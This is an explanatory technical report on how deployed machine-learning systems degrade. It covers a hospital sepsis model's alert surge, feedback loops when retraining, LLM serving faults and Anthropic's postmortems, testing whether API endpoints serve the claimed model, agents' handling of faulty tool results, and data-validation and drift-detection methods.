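The University of Michigan's hospital paused the alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient. Its nurses had reported more alerts than they could handle. They had noticed a change in the total number of alerts, which is easier to see than an error in an individual score.

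Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, so their study does not show whether the extra alerts were false. The University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* gives two possible explanations for the increase. The hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average and more of them may have needed an alert. The model may also have done worse on patients with a new disease. Even accurate alerts can be too many for staff to answer. Many hospitals had also designed their response for bacterial sepsis, and that response may not suit a patient with COVID-19.

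Nurses would also have struggled to judge the accuracy themselves, because most sepsis alerts are false even in normal times. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports six false alerts for every true one at the threshold its researchers chose. If that rose to twelve, a nurse would need to follow up many alerts to be sure the ratio had changed.

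Pausing the alerts also has a downside, though its size is unclear. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* combined 18 studies and found that patients had a 19% lower risk of death where hospitals used sepsis alerts. The studies covered various alert systems in emergency departments, so the figure may not apply to the Epic model on hospital wards. Wong and colleagues had written earlier that sepsis warning systems had not reliably improved outcomes.

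### Models that change what they learn from

When a system acts on its predictions, it can change the outcomes that later become its training data. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. In the paper's example, a bank charges a higher interest rate to a borrower whose predicted risk is high, and the higher rate makes the borrower more likely to fail to repay.

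Ordinary machine learning assumes that cases and outcomes come from one fixed distribution. Perdomo and colleagues instead write D(θ) for the distribution that results when the bank uses a model with settings θ. Each retraining chooses the settings with the lowest average loss on the data produced by the previous model:

θ_next = the θ′ that minimises the average loss on D(θ_current)

A model is performatively stable if this step returns the same model.

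Suppose a group of borrowers would default 8% of the time at the standard interest rate. The bank charges more interest when its model predicts more risk, and each percentage point of predicted risk adds half a point to the actual default rate. If the model predicts a default rate of p, the actual rate is 8% + 0.5p, and the next model learns to predict that rate.

| Model | Predicted default rate | Actual default rate |
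|---|---|---|
| First model, trained on loans at the standard rate | 8% | 12% |
| After one retraining | 12% | 14% |
| After two | 14% | 15% |
| After three | 15% | 15.5% |
| After many | 16% | 16% |

To the bank, the model seems to have underestimated the risk at first and improved with each retraining. The final predictions match the outcomes exactly, but the borrowers default twice as often as they would at the standard rate. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows more generally that a model can shape outcomes while no efficient test can distinguish its predictions from the actual outcomes.

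The stable model does not have the lowest error. Its average squared error is 0.16 × 0.84, or about 0.134. A model that predicted 0% for everyone would keep the interest rate at the standard level, where 8% default, so its average squared error would be 0.08. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the stable model and the one with the lowest error are close together under certain conditions, but they can still differ.

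*Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) separates the effect of introducing a model from the effect of retraining it. In the example, introducing a bank's model raises defaults from 8% to 12%, and the first retraining raises them to 14%. To measure the effect of introducing the model, the bank needs to know what the default rate would be without it, which is difficult once the bank has used a model for years.

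Retraining settles in this example because the distance from 16% halves each time. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it settles in general if the loss function is well behaved and the outcomes respond weakly enough to the model. If each point of predicted risk added more than one point to the default rate, the predictions would keep climbing. Retraining can also alternate forever, as in their artificial example where the outcome is always the opposite of the prediction. A traffic forecast might alternate in a similar way if drivers avoid every road predicted to be busy.

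The bank's fraud model has another feedback loop, because the bank rarely learns whether a declined payment was fraudulent. If the model learns to decline a certain type of fraud and the bank leaves declined payments out of the next training set, the new model gets few examples of that fraud and may start to approve it again. If the bank instead labels every declined payment as fraud, the new model learns to treat legitimate payments that the old model declined as fraud. The bank could approve a small random share of the payments that the model would decline and learn from their outcomes, but it would pay for any fraud among them.

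### When frequent retraining helps

Frequent retraining is most useful when the population changes quickly, labels arrive quickly, and the model's decisions have little effect on the labels. A model that predicts clicks on adverts gets many of its labels within minutes, but none for adverts it doesn't show.

Correct labels for a fraud model arrive slowly because they depend on cardholders disputing payments. Suppose cardholders dispute 40% of frauds within a week. If the bank trains on last week's payments and treats every undisputed payment as honest, 60% of the frauds have the wrong label. Retraining every night on the newest payments would then teach the model that the newest types of fraud are mostly honest payments.

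Automatic retraining can also carry a fault into the next model, as happened with the −1 error codes in the Google example. Suppose the bank trains a new model each night on that day's payments, and the three-hour fault from the exposure example occurs in the afternoon. Engineers repair the feed by evening, but the 10,800 faulty records remain in the training data. They make up only 0.25% of the day's 4.3 million payments, so they may do little harm if they are spread evenly across types of shop. But if they all come from one type of shop, the new model may misjudge that type all the next day, even though its live inputs are correct.

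Training on the past ninety days would dilute the faulty records, but they would stay in the data for ninety days unless someone removed them. The convergence result of Perdomo and colleagues does not apply here, because it assumes that the same model always produces the same distribution of data, and an upstream fault can change the data without any change to the model.

The bank can avoid much of this risk by automating the training but not the release. It can train a new model every night, compare its decisions with the current model's on the same payments, and hold back the new model if the decisions differ more than expected. It should also keep an older model and its training data from before the fault could have begun, because if the fault went unnoticed for several weeks, yesterday's model may also have been trained on the faulty data.

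## How serving software, hardware and settings change a model's output

The outputs of the bank's model can change even when its inputs are correct and on time and nobody has retrained it, because the model file holds only the weights, the numbers set in training. The serving software determines how precisely the computer stores those numbers, in what order it adds them and which machine handles each request. For a language model, the software also supplies instructions, earlier conversation and access to other programs. Any resulting loss belongs to the serving bracket of the sum in the first section.

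The best public evidence concerns large language models, which many customers rent from a provider instead of running themselves.

### Rounding and the load on a server

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one. A setting called temperature controls how random this choice is. At temperature 0 the software always picks the most probable token, so the same question should get the same answer.

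In practice, a language model often gives different outputs for the same input, because computers round numbers and the order of additions can change the rounded result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,230, 4 and 4. If it works from left to right, it rounds 1,234 to 1,230 twice and ends with 1,230. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,238, which it rounds to 1,240. Real processors keep more digits, but a language model does billions of calculations for each token, and a tiny difference can change which token it chooses when two are almost equally probable.

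*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, explains why the order of addition changes. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch. If the batch is large, each processor core can do all the additions for one request. If it is small, that would leave some cores idle, so the software splits a request's additions among several cores and then combines the partial sums. Batch size depends on how many other people are using the service, so the answer to a question can depend on traffic, even though no information passes between users.

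Qwen3-235B, a large open model, gave 80 different answers when it was sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. The most common answer appeared 78 times. All the answers matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave "New York City". With software that adds numbers in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, this software raised the time from 26 to 42 seconds, though its code had been little optimised.

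Both birthplaces are correct, so the experiment doesn't show that batch size makes answers worse. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that batch size and the number and version of the processors can also affect accuracy. The effect is greatest in reasoning models, which write out many steps before they answer, because an early difference can lead to a different conclusion. A fraud model that produces a single score doesn't have these steps, so rounding matters mainly for scores close to the threshold.

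Batch effects also complicate replay, in which a team reruns logged inputs through a chosen version of the system. Even the same version may give different answers the second time, so the team has to know how much the answers normally vary before it can treat a difference as a fault.

A provider may also round the weights themselves to save memory, a practice called quantization. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight but only 35 gigabytes at 4 bits. The rounding changes the model's probabilities for every request, regardless of traffic. *compar:IA* (2026), a paper by the developers of a French government website where people compare language models, warns that some hosts may serve versions with 8 bits or fewer per weight without disclosing it.

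### Anthropic's three faults of August 2025

*A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) describes in unusual detail three faults in serving software that made some answers from Anthropic's Claude language models worse in August and September 2025. Anthropic runs these models on three kinds of processor, from Amazon, Nvidia and Google, each of which needs its own optimisations.

| Fault | In effect on Anthropic's own service | Models |
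|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | From 5 August; fix released on 4 September and complete by 16 September | Sonnet 4 |
| Corrupted tokens | 25 August to 2 September | Sonnet 4; Opus 4 and 4.1 until 28 August |
| Wrong list of most probable tokens | From 25 or 26 August (Anthropic gives both dates) to 4 September for Haiku 3.5 and 12 September for Opus 3 | Haiku 3.5; possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 |

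Anthropic at first misrouted 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4 to servers it had set up for very long inputs. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they spread traffic across servers, which unintentionally sent more short requests to the long-input servers. The misrouted share peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. Anthropic does not explain why those servers gave worse answers to short requests.

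**Corrupted tokens** came from a wrong setting on the Google processors. The setting occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely, so an English answer might contain a Thai or Chinese word, or code might have an obvious syntax error.

**The wrong list of tokens** has a longer history. To avoid nonsense, the software chooses only among the most probable tokens, up to a combined probability such as 99%. Finding these tokens exactly is slow because a large model is spread over many chips, so Anthropic used a faster method called approximate top-k. This method may make mistakes about the least probable tokens on the list, where mistakes should hardly matter.

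In December 2024, engineers noticed that the software sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature 0, and added a workaround. They later traced the problem to a mismatch in number precision. The model computed probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, which translates code into processor instructions, had converted some steps to 32 bits to make them faster. This 16-bit format stores 0.4101 and 0.4106 as the same number, so two tokens with those probabilities could tie in a 16-bit step but not in a 32-bit one.

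In late August 2025, the engineers corrected the precision and removed the workaround, which they thought was no longer necessary. But the workaround had been hiding a separate fault in approximate top-k, which sometimes returned completely wrong tokens. The repair therefore made the answers worse, much as correcting an input can harm a model that has learned to fit the error.

The fault appeared only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, and it could appear or disappear depending on whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt might work once and fail the next time. Anthropic never reproduced the fault on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there anyway. It now uses an exact method, which is slightly less efficient.

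### How an average hides a bad server

Anthropic does not say how much accuracy the misrouted requests lost. Suppose they lost 20 percentage points, falling from 80% to 60%. When 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the overall accuracy falls by

0.008 × 20 = 0.16 percentage points

A test with 1,000 questions at 80% accuracy has a standard error of

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000) = 0.013, or 1.3 percentage points

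The standard error is the typical size of the random error in the result. Here it is eight times as large as the fall, so the test would almost certainly miss the fault. The test would need about 250,000 questions for the fall to equal two standard errors.

In the worst hour, when 16% of requests were misrouted, the average would have fallen by 3.2 points, or about 2.5 standard errors. A test could have detected this drop only if it ran during that hour and its questions were routed the same way as customers' requests. A test run directly on a correctly configured server would never have detected the problem.

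Testing each type of server separately makes the fault much easier to find. With only 100 questions per type, the 20-point difference would have a standard error of 6.3 points, so it would be more than three standard errors from zero. But somebody has to think of splitting the results by server, and there are many other ways to split them, such as by region, processor or input length.

The average is also a poor guide to what individual users experienced. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, during this period had at least one message misrouted. Even if misrouting had stayed at 0.8% and affected messages at random, someone who sent 20 messages would have had a 15% chance of having at least one misrouted. In practice, the software tended to send follow-up messages to the same server as before, so some users got a series of bad answers while others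 got none, which made their complaints look contradictory.

Anthropic gives several other reasons why it took weeks to find the faults:

- Its benchmarks were noisy, and Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. A stray foreign word may not change the final answer that a benchmark marks.
- Each fault had different symptoms on different platforms and at different rates.
- Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported.
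- Complaints jumped on 29 August, but the team did not immediately connect them with that day's routine traffic change.

Anthropic has since developed tests that better distinguish working versions from broken ones, and it plans to run quality tests continuously on its live systems. Testing on live systems can help detect the routing problem because the test requests can be misrouted too.

This account comes from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in how customers see these events. The company says it never reduces quality because of demand or server load. It did not publish the data an outsider would need to check either this claim or the shares of misrouted requests.

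### Effort, memory and instructions

The following spring, Claude Code users complained again for more than a month. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, attributes the complaints to three changes in the software around the model. Customers who used the models through Anthropic's API did not have these problems.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default effort setting, which affects how long the model reasons before it acts, from high to medium. At high effort, some users had waited so long that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort was much faster and only slightly less capable, but users disagreed, and the company reversed the change on 7 April. The change was a deliberate trade-off, but it affected anyone who had tested the product in February much as a fault would have. The model's name stayed the same, and most users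 kept the default setting.

On 26 March, Anthropic released a change meant to save money for users who returned to an old session. If a session had been idle for more than an hour, the software was supposed to delete the model's earlier reasoning once. Because of a coding error, it instead deleted this reasoning at every later turn. Claude still had a record of its actions but increasingly lacked the reasoning behind them, so it repeated itself and made odd choices. Anthropic fixed the error on 10 April.

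Code review and several kinds of tests failed to catch this error. It occurred only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, which a short automated test is unlikely to include. Two unrelated experiments also made it harder to reproduce, and one of them suppressed it in most command-line sessions. Anthropic's staff often used a different version from customers, and the company now wants more staff to use the public version.

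On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt, the text that the software puts before a user's request. The instruction was to write at most 25 words between tool calls and at most 100 words in a final answer, unless the task required more. Weeks of internal testing had shown no loss. The company then ran broader evaluations, removing lines of the prompt to measure the effect of each. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

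A 3% drop on one evaluation is fairly weak evidence by itself. Anthropic does not give the number of questions or say whether it means 3% or three percentage points. If two versions each answer 1,000 different questions at about 80% accuracy, the difference has a standard error of 1.8 points, and a team that tests many lines on many evaluations should expect a few drops of this size by chance. The drop is more convincing because both models showed it, though if they answered the same questions, some of the same chance effects may have influenced both results. Removing the instruction was reasonable anyway, because doing so had little downside.

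This is again the company's own account. The three changes affected different users at different times, and from 26 March to 7 April the lower effort and the memory error overlapped. An outsider who saw only the answers would have struggled to tell their effects apart.

### Testing a service from the outside

A customer who can't see the servers can test whether two services behave like the same model. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes this as a standard statistical problem. The tester sends the same prompts many times to a trusted copy of the model and to the service, then checks whether the two sets of answers could have come from the same distribution.

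Their best test counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. Call this count k, let a and a′ be two answers from the trusted copy, and let b and b′ be two answers from the service. The distance between the two sources is

average k(a, a′) + average k(b, b′) − 2 × average k(a, b)

Suppose each answer is a single word, "yes" or "no". The trusted copy answers "yes" 90% of the time, and the service answers "yes" 70% of the time. Two answers from the trusted copy match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, two from the service match with probability 0.58, and one from each match with probability 0.66. The distance is 0.82 + 0.58 − 2 × 0.66 = 0.08. If both sources answered "yes" 90% of the time, the distance would be zero. With real samples it is rarely zero even when the sources behave identically, so the tester shuffles the answers between the two sources many times to see how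 large the distance gets by chance.

Gao and colleagues first tried the test on models they had altered themselves, for example by quantization. With about ten answers per prompt, it detected the change in a median of 77% of trials. In the summer of 2024, they tested 31 endpoints (the addresses at which providers offer a model) for four of Meta's open Llama models. The output of eleven endpoints differed detectably from that of the weights Meta had released. These were all four endpoints at Perplexity, three of four at Amazon Bedrock, two of four at Groq, one of four at Fireworks and one of two at Replicate. The test found no difference at Azure, Deepinfra, Together or Anyscale. One of the researchers co-founded Together, but the team states that it did not share the work with any provider before publication.

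These endpoints are now out of date. Different output is also not necessarily worse, and on programming tasks the measured distance explained only about 39% of the variation in the differences between the services' accuracies. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which applied the test to unofficial resellers of commercial models, warns that a pass covers only the samples tested and does not certify that the service is faithful.

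Repeated tests of the same endpoint can show when it changes, but each test requires hundreds of answers. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) describe a much cheaper method that works when a service reveals the probabilities of the most likely tokens. They send the single letter "x", ask for one token and record the logarithms of these probabilities. The values fluctuate even when nobody has changed the endpoint, partly because of batch size, so they compare averages over many requests. At one OpenAI model's prices, hourly testing would cost about $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for the method of Gao and colleagues.

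Researchers monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them on open models. They could not confirm the changes. Two of the providers they asked refused to give details, and two did not reply. Anthropic was not among the ten providers, so the study can't be used to check the company's accounts.

Most of the endpoints served open models, so the contrast with closed models is smaller than it looks from the number 34. If all the endpoints at OpenAI, Azure and xAI served closed models, the rates were about 1.1 changes a year for an open model and 0.3 for a closed one. The difference is still clear, although a customer might expect open models to be more stable because their weights are public.

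Fewer than a quarter of the endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, return token probabilities. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) developed a test that detects model changes from the answers alone. It looks for prompts whose first output token varies when they are sent repeatedly at temperature 0. This variation occurs because two tokens are almost equally likely and rounding affects which one is chosen. A slight change in the model usually makes one token clearly more likely, so the other stops appearing.

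The researchers monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days with this method and found eight lasting changes. The provider Together had announced one of them in its public log, saying it was redirecting requests for Mistral-7B to a different model, Ministral-3-14B. This at least shows that the method can detect a real change. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) instead uses the same fixed prompts for every endpoint, which avoids searching for new ones each time.

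Hosts' speed and limits can also break a pipeline, but none of these tests compares them. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) examined hosts of open models in the last quarter of 2025. Some of the models were available from 23 hosts. Listed prices were fairly similar, but speed, maximum input length and error handling varied more. Some hosts may return the wrong error code or an empty error message, so the customer's software may not switch to its fallback. The team did not compare the quality of the answers, and it works for the company that runs AI Ping, the service that supplied the data.

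### Tools that return wrong values

An agent is a language model that can call other programs, known as tools, and choose its next step based on their results. It might look up a balance, book a flight or change a file. Each tool is an upstream system, and many of its faults resemble those described in earlier sections.

Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, used fault injection, deliberately introducing realistic faults to test how agents respond. He ran six models on 24 simulated tasks, such as trading shares and booking travel. In each trial with a fault, one tool call went wrong and later calls worked normally. The call timed out, the tool was missing, the tool rejected a parameter as if someone had renamed it, or the tool returned a plausible but wrong value, such as a number that was 20–60% too high or too low, or a list with an item missing.

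Another model, without being told whether there had been a fault, read what the agent wrote next and labelled whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. Its labels agreed with a human's in 86% of the 92 trials that both assessed.

| What the tool did | Agent treated the result as a problem | Same final state as a fault-free run |
|---|---|---|
| Worked normally | 26.8% | 63.3% |
| Timed out | 91.6% | 59.6% |
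| Was missing | 91.2% | 39.9% |
| Rejected a parameter | 91.2% | 59.2% |
| Returned a wrong value | 58.8% | 60.4% |

The agents noticed almost every explicit error but missed many wrong values. They reported a problem in 58.8% of trials with a wrong value, but this overstates how often they detected one, because they also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials in which the call had worked. If they would have reported a problem in 26.8% of the wrong-value trials anyway, the wrong value itself prompted a report in only about 44% of the remaining trials.

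The last column needs a similar comparison because, even without a fault, two runs of the same task by the same model ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. Compared with that rate, only a missing tool clearly did harm. But the column covers only the state of the simulated files, bookings and accounts. If a tool returns the wrong balance, an agent can leave the account correct and still tell the customer the wrong amount.

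Two possible remedies did not help in Kraishan's tests. The first was to use reasoning models. Three of them detected faults at a rate 9.3 percentage points lower than ordinary models from the same families, although they changed their next action more often and recovered about equally often. The second was to tell models to check every tool result. Two models detected 59.6% of wrong values with this instruction and 60.6% without it. However, both came from one family, and Kraishan cites earlier work in which a short warning did help models that had to judge a single result. Some of the models tested were also fairly old, so newer ones may do better.

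These results matter for a pipeline that uses an agent to check other systems. If the bank asked an agent to review suspicious payments and the customer database returned an outdated balance, the agent might well accept it. Kraishan recommends checking the values before the agent receives them, as well as counting the tools' errors.

Four other studies from 2026 introduce faults in different ways:

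- *ReliabilityBench* (2026) compares no faults with a fault level of 0.2, while also rewording the tasks. A tool can return either an error message or an altered response.
- *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) uses seven types of fault, including outdated and contradictory information, with settings from 0 to 0.5 for each step. It tests plausible wrong outputs separately.
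- *ToolMisuseBench* (2026) uses simulated tools and a fixed plan of faults, so that researchers can repeat exactly the same test with another agent.
- *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) puts a wrong but valid value into the agent's request to a tool and compares the result with a run of the same task without the error.

Small fault rates add up over many steps, as they did over the bank's twenty feeds. At 10% per step, a ten-step task has a 65% chance of at least one fault. Two agents that face the same rate per step can therefore have very different numbers of faults if one takes more steps.

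*SSCBench* (2026) raises a further problem with such tests. Two agents can get the same fault and the same final result even though only one of them had a chance to discover the error. After a tool returns a wrong value, later calls may reveal the correct one before the agent acts, only afterwards, or not at all. In Kraishan's experiment, later calls worked normally, so an agent that happened to look up the same value again could correct its mistake without having noticed the error the first time.

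## How loss of performance is detected before the outcomes are known

The surest way to tell whether a model has got worse is to compare its predictions with the outcomes, but this is possible only after the label delay, which is days or weeks for card fraud and can be months or years for clinical outcomes. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, calls this wait the blind period. He writes that payment companies often wait 120 days or more before they evaluate a fraud model, and that legal duties to monitor a system assume outcome data that do not exist yet.

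Fraud counts can mislead when only some of the labels have arrived. Suppose, as before, that cardholders dispute 40% of frauds within a week. A chart of known frauds by week of payment will then show about 60% fewer frauds in the newest week, even if the amount of fraud hasn't changed. The bank can avoid this by comparing each week's count with the counts for earlier weeks at the same age, but this works only if cardholders keep reporting fraud at the same speed.

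*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) shows how delayed labels can prevent detection, using a simulation of a mental-health classifier. An alarm was set to go off when precision, the share of flagged cases that are correct, fell more than 5% below its starting level. With immediate labels, this happened soon after the model began to get worse. When labels were delayed by months to years, which is realistic for mental-health outcomes, the alarm did not go off before the simulation ended.

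Teams therefore watch substitutes for accuracy, starting with the data that go into the model.

### Checking data against a schema

Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues (2019), in *Data Validation for Machine Learning*, describe the system Google uses for data validation, the automatic checking of incoming data against expected types, ranges and distributions. It relies on a schema, a file that lists what engineers expect of each feature. For the bank's merchant code, the schema might contain these entries:

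| Property | Expected | A fault this would catch |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Text | Codes that arrive as numbers |
| Presence | 100% of payments | A renamed or dropped column |
| Number of values | Exactly one | A list of codes where there should be one |
| Allowed values | A list of known codes | "742" instead of "0742" |

The software drafts the schema from existing data, and engineers then correct it and manage it like program code. When an unknown value arrives, the software suggests adding it to the list of allowed values. If the payment network split its code for electronics shops in two, the bank's engineers would find out before the model had spent months treating those shops as "other". But an engineer who accepts every suggestion without checking it will eventually add an error to the list.

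A schema misses faults that produce allowed values. An amount in pence is still a positive number, and Equifax's wrong scores were still ordinary credit scores. Google's system therefore also compares the training data with the live data. The skew check described earlier matches records that appear in both and compares them feature by feature. The system also compares how often each value occurs in the two sets.

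For this second comparison, Google first considered standard statistical distances, but Colyer reports that product teams had trouble understanding them and so couldn't choose sensible alarm levels. Google settled on the largest change in the share of any single value. If the error code −1 rises from 0% to 3% of a feature's values and the other values' shares shrink in proportion, the distance is 0.03, and the alert shows −1 as the value to investigate. This works well for codes and categories but is less useful for payment amounts, because a large shift can be spread over thousands of amounts whose shares each change very little.

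One Google team, whose model helps collect feedback from app users, used the validation system to find three problems in its data. The live data had more features than the training data, one training feature contained unexpected text in many examples, and another feature had live values that never occurred in training. The last problem did the most harm. Separate programs produced the live and training versions of that feature, one in lower case and the other in camel case, as in "electronicsShop", so the model treated them as different values. The team converted the training values to lower case, which measurably improved the model, though Google gives no figure. A second team was moving to a new machine-learning platform when validation showed that many of its training examples lacked features, which led the team to a bug in the code that generated the data.

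Google also uses the schema to test training code. The system generates artificial records that the schema allows and briefly runs the training code on them. The test fails if, for example, the code takes the logarithm of a number that the schema allows to be zero. About 6% of these test runs find an error, either in the code or in a schema that is too loose.

*Auto-Validate* (2021) tested automatic checks by changing the columns in 11 public prediction tasks, which reduced the quality of the predictions by up to 78%. The checks caught the change in eight tasks and raised no false alarms, but they missed it in the other three, including the task with the 78% fall. The share of faults caught is therefore a poor measure of the share of damage prevented.

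Checks on batches of data can also find a problem too late. Google's checks work on batches, and Bayram, Ahmed and Hallin (2025), in *End-to-End Data Quality-Driven Framework for Machine Learning in Production Environment*, point out that they are not optimised for real-time use. By the time a check on a day's payments fails, the bank has acted on all of them. The bank can check the type and range of each value before it scores a payment, and use its fallback if the check fails. A check on a distribution needs many records, but at 50 payments a second the bank has 15,000 after five minutes. Bayram and colleagues built a lighter system for a vacuum pump in a steel plant and report a 12% improvement in the model's performance. Their system also retrains the model automatically, so the checks may not account for all of the improvement.

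### Meta's GATE method

When a model has thousands of features, some are nearly always broken, but most of these faults don't matter. *Moving Fast With Broken Data* (Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier alarm at Meta that notified an engineer whenever the share of non-missing values in a feature dropped by more than 30%. It raised so many false alarms that engineers silenced it.

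Meta needed an alarm because it retrains many models every few hours or days, often faster than engineers can repair a fault in the data. The retrained model learns from the faulty data and then passes its validation test because the test data have the same fault. The team wanted to block such models before release without blocking so many that the live models became out of date.

Its method, GATE, has four main steps:

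1. **Summarise each day.** For every feature, GATE computes the share of non-missing values, the mean, the standard deviation, the number of different values, the share of the most common value, and the distance between that day's distribution and the previous day's.
2. **Group similar features.** GATE uses about a month of these summaries to find features that tend to change together, such as whether a user watched a video for one second, two seconds or five.
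3. **Measure how unusual the day is.** GATE subtracts the average of the previous seven days from each statistic and divides by the standard deviation over those days. It drops the sign and averages the results within each group.
4. **Compare the day with earlier days.** GATE finds the most similar earlier days without a known failure and raises an alarm if even these are unusually far away. A quiet Sunday can therefore match other Sundays, even if it looks nothing like Saturday.

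Suppose 98% of payments normally have a shop rating, with a daily standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. If this share falls to 96%, it is four standard deviations from its average. If the rating is grouped with three other features that are exactly at their averages, the group's result is 1. If all four features move by four standard deviations, it is 4. GATE therefore ignores one broken feature among several similar ones, which a model can usually tolerate, but it could also miss a fault in the feature in the group that the model relies on most.

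Shankar and colleagues tested GATE on two Instagram pipelines that predict whether a user will click on a recommended post. Each had more than 20,000 features and about a month of data from the summer of 2022. A day counted as a failure if the model's loss rose too much, its predicted probabilities no longer fitted the outcomes, or clicks fell sharply. The team set each method's alarm threshold so that the method caught 90% of failures, then measured precision, the share of alarms that were correct.

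GATE's precision was on average 2.1 times that of an earlier method that also compares each day with similar past days. The factor was 2.9 on one pipeline and 1.3 on the other. The second pipeline failed on 44–59% of days, depending on how severe a failure had to be to count, so an alarm that went off every day would have been right about half the time. This left little room for improvement. On the same pipeline, GATE did slightly worse than the earlier method when precision was averaged over many alarm levels.

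The result for the first pipeline is based on few failures. By the strictest definition, it failed on 17% of days, or about five days in a month. To catch 90% of five failures, a method has to catch all five, so a single difficult day can change the precision greatly. GATE also needs to know which earlier days were failures. Instagram learns this quickly from whether users click, but the bank would have to wait for disputes. The method seems promising for large recommendation systems, but the factor of 2.1 shouldn't be expected elsewhere.

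### Two common drift statistics

Most monitoring tools run a separate drift test on each feature. A popular choice is the two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares a reference sample with a recent one. Let F(x) be the share of values in a sample that are at most x. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two samples:

D = max over x of |F_reference(x) − F_recent(x)|

If 60.0% of payments used to be £50 or less, 60.2% are now, and the gap is smaller at every other amount, then D = 0.002. With n records in each sample, the gap is significant at the 5% level if D is above roughly 1.36 × √(2/n), meaning that a gap this large would occur less than 5% of the time if nothing had changed.

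With a million records in each sample, the limit is 0.0019, so the change from 60.0% to 60.2% is significant. With a thousand records, the limit is 0.061, and the test would miss a change of five percentage points. The test checks whether the two distributions are exactly the same. Customers never spend in exactly the same way two weeks running, so with enough records the test nearly always finds a difference, whether or not the bank's model is performing worse.

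Testing many features adds false alarms that are due to chance alone. If the bank tests 500 features every day at the 1% level and nothing has changed, it should expect

500 × 0.01 = 5 false alarms a day

Testing at the 0.002% level would reduce false alarms to one in a hundred days. But with a million records, the limit for D would rise only to 0.0034, so the bank would still get alarms about real changes far too small to matter.

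Repeating a test over time has a similar effect. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) notes that someone who checks a model every day at the 5% level is almost certain to get a false alarm within a year. If the checks are independent, they should produce about 18 false alarms in that time. The paper proposes a monitor that keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below a chosen limit. But the monitor checks whether predicted probabilities still fit the outcomes, so the bank would have to wait for its labels.

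The population stability index, which is common in banking, measures the size of a change and ignores the number of records. The bank sorts a feature's values into groups. If e is a group's share in the reference data and a is its share in the recent data, the index is

sum over all groups of (a − e) × ln(a / e)

Suppose the share of payments without a shop rating doubles from 10% to 20%, while the mix of the remaining ratings stays the same. The missing values contribute (0.20 − 0.10) × ln(0.20/0.10) = 0.069 to the index, and the others contribute (0.80 − 0.90) × ln(0.80/0.90) = 0.012. The total is 0.08, below the common alarm level of 0.1. Solozobov describes 0.2 as the usual sign of a significant shift in financial services, and missing values would have to reach about 27% for the index to get that high. He adds that such levels have no theoretical grounding or known error rates.

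The two tests give opposite results for the same fault. If the bank stores a missing rating as −1, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is 0.10, about 50 times the limit for a million records. Neither test helps much in deciding what to do, because neither shows whether the extra missing ratings are scattered harmlessly over all payments or belong to every online shop in the country.

### Harmless alarms and missed faults

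Many researchers criticise drift tests because most of the changes the tests detect are harmless. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a review of research and practice, notes that these shifts may not affect a model's overall performance. *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* (2021) found that common measures of distance between distributions did not reliably predict how much accuracy changed on data with naturally occurring differences. Most of the differences between the Michigan hospital's two versions of the data were also harmless.

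As evidence to the contrary, Colyer reports that Google's product teams fixed most of the anomalies their system found in one 30-day period. But many of Google's checks look for specific errors, such as a missing feature or an unknown value, and engineers had reviewed what each feature should look like. An engineer has much less to act on when the only finding is a significant difference between one week's payments and another's.

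Shankar and colleagues think the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is poorly suited to this job because it uses only the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. In their example, 1% of a feature's values become extreme outliers, which may hardly affect the model but can produce a large test result. By the standard definition, these outliers can raise D, the largest gap, by at most 0.01, but with a million records that is still five times the limit for significance. They got better results with the Wasserstein distance, which adds up the gaps over the whole range of values, though testing it for significance was too slow for their largest datasets.

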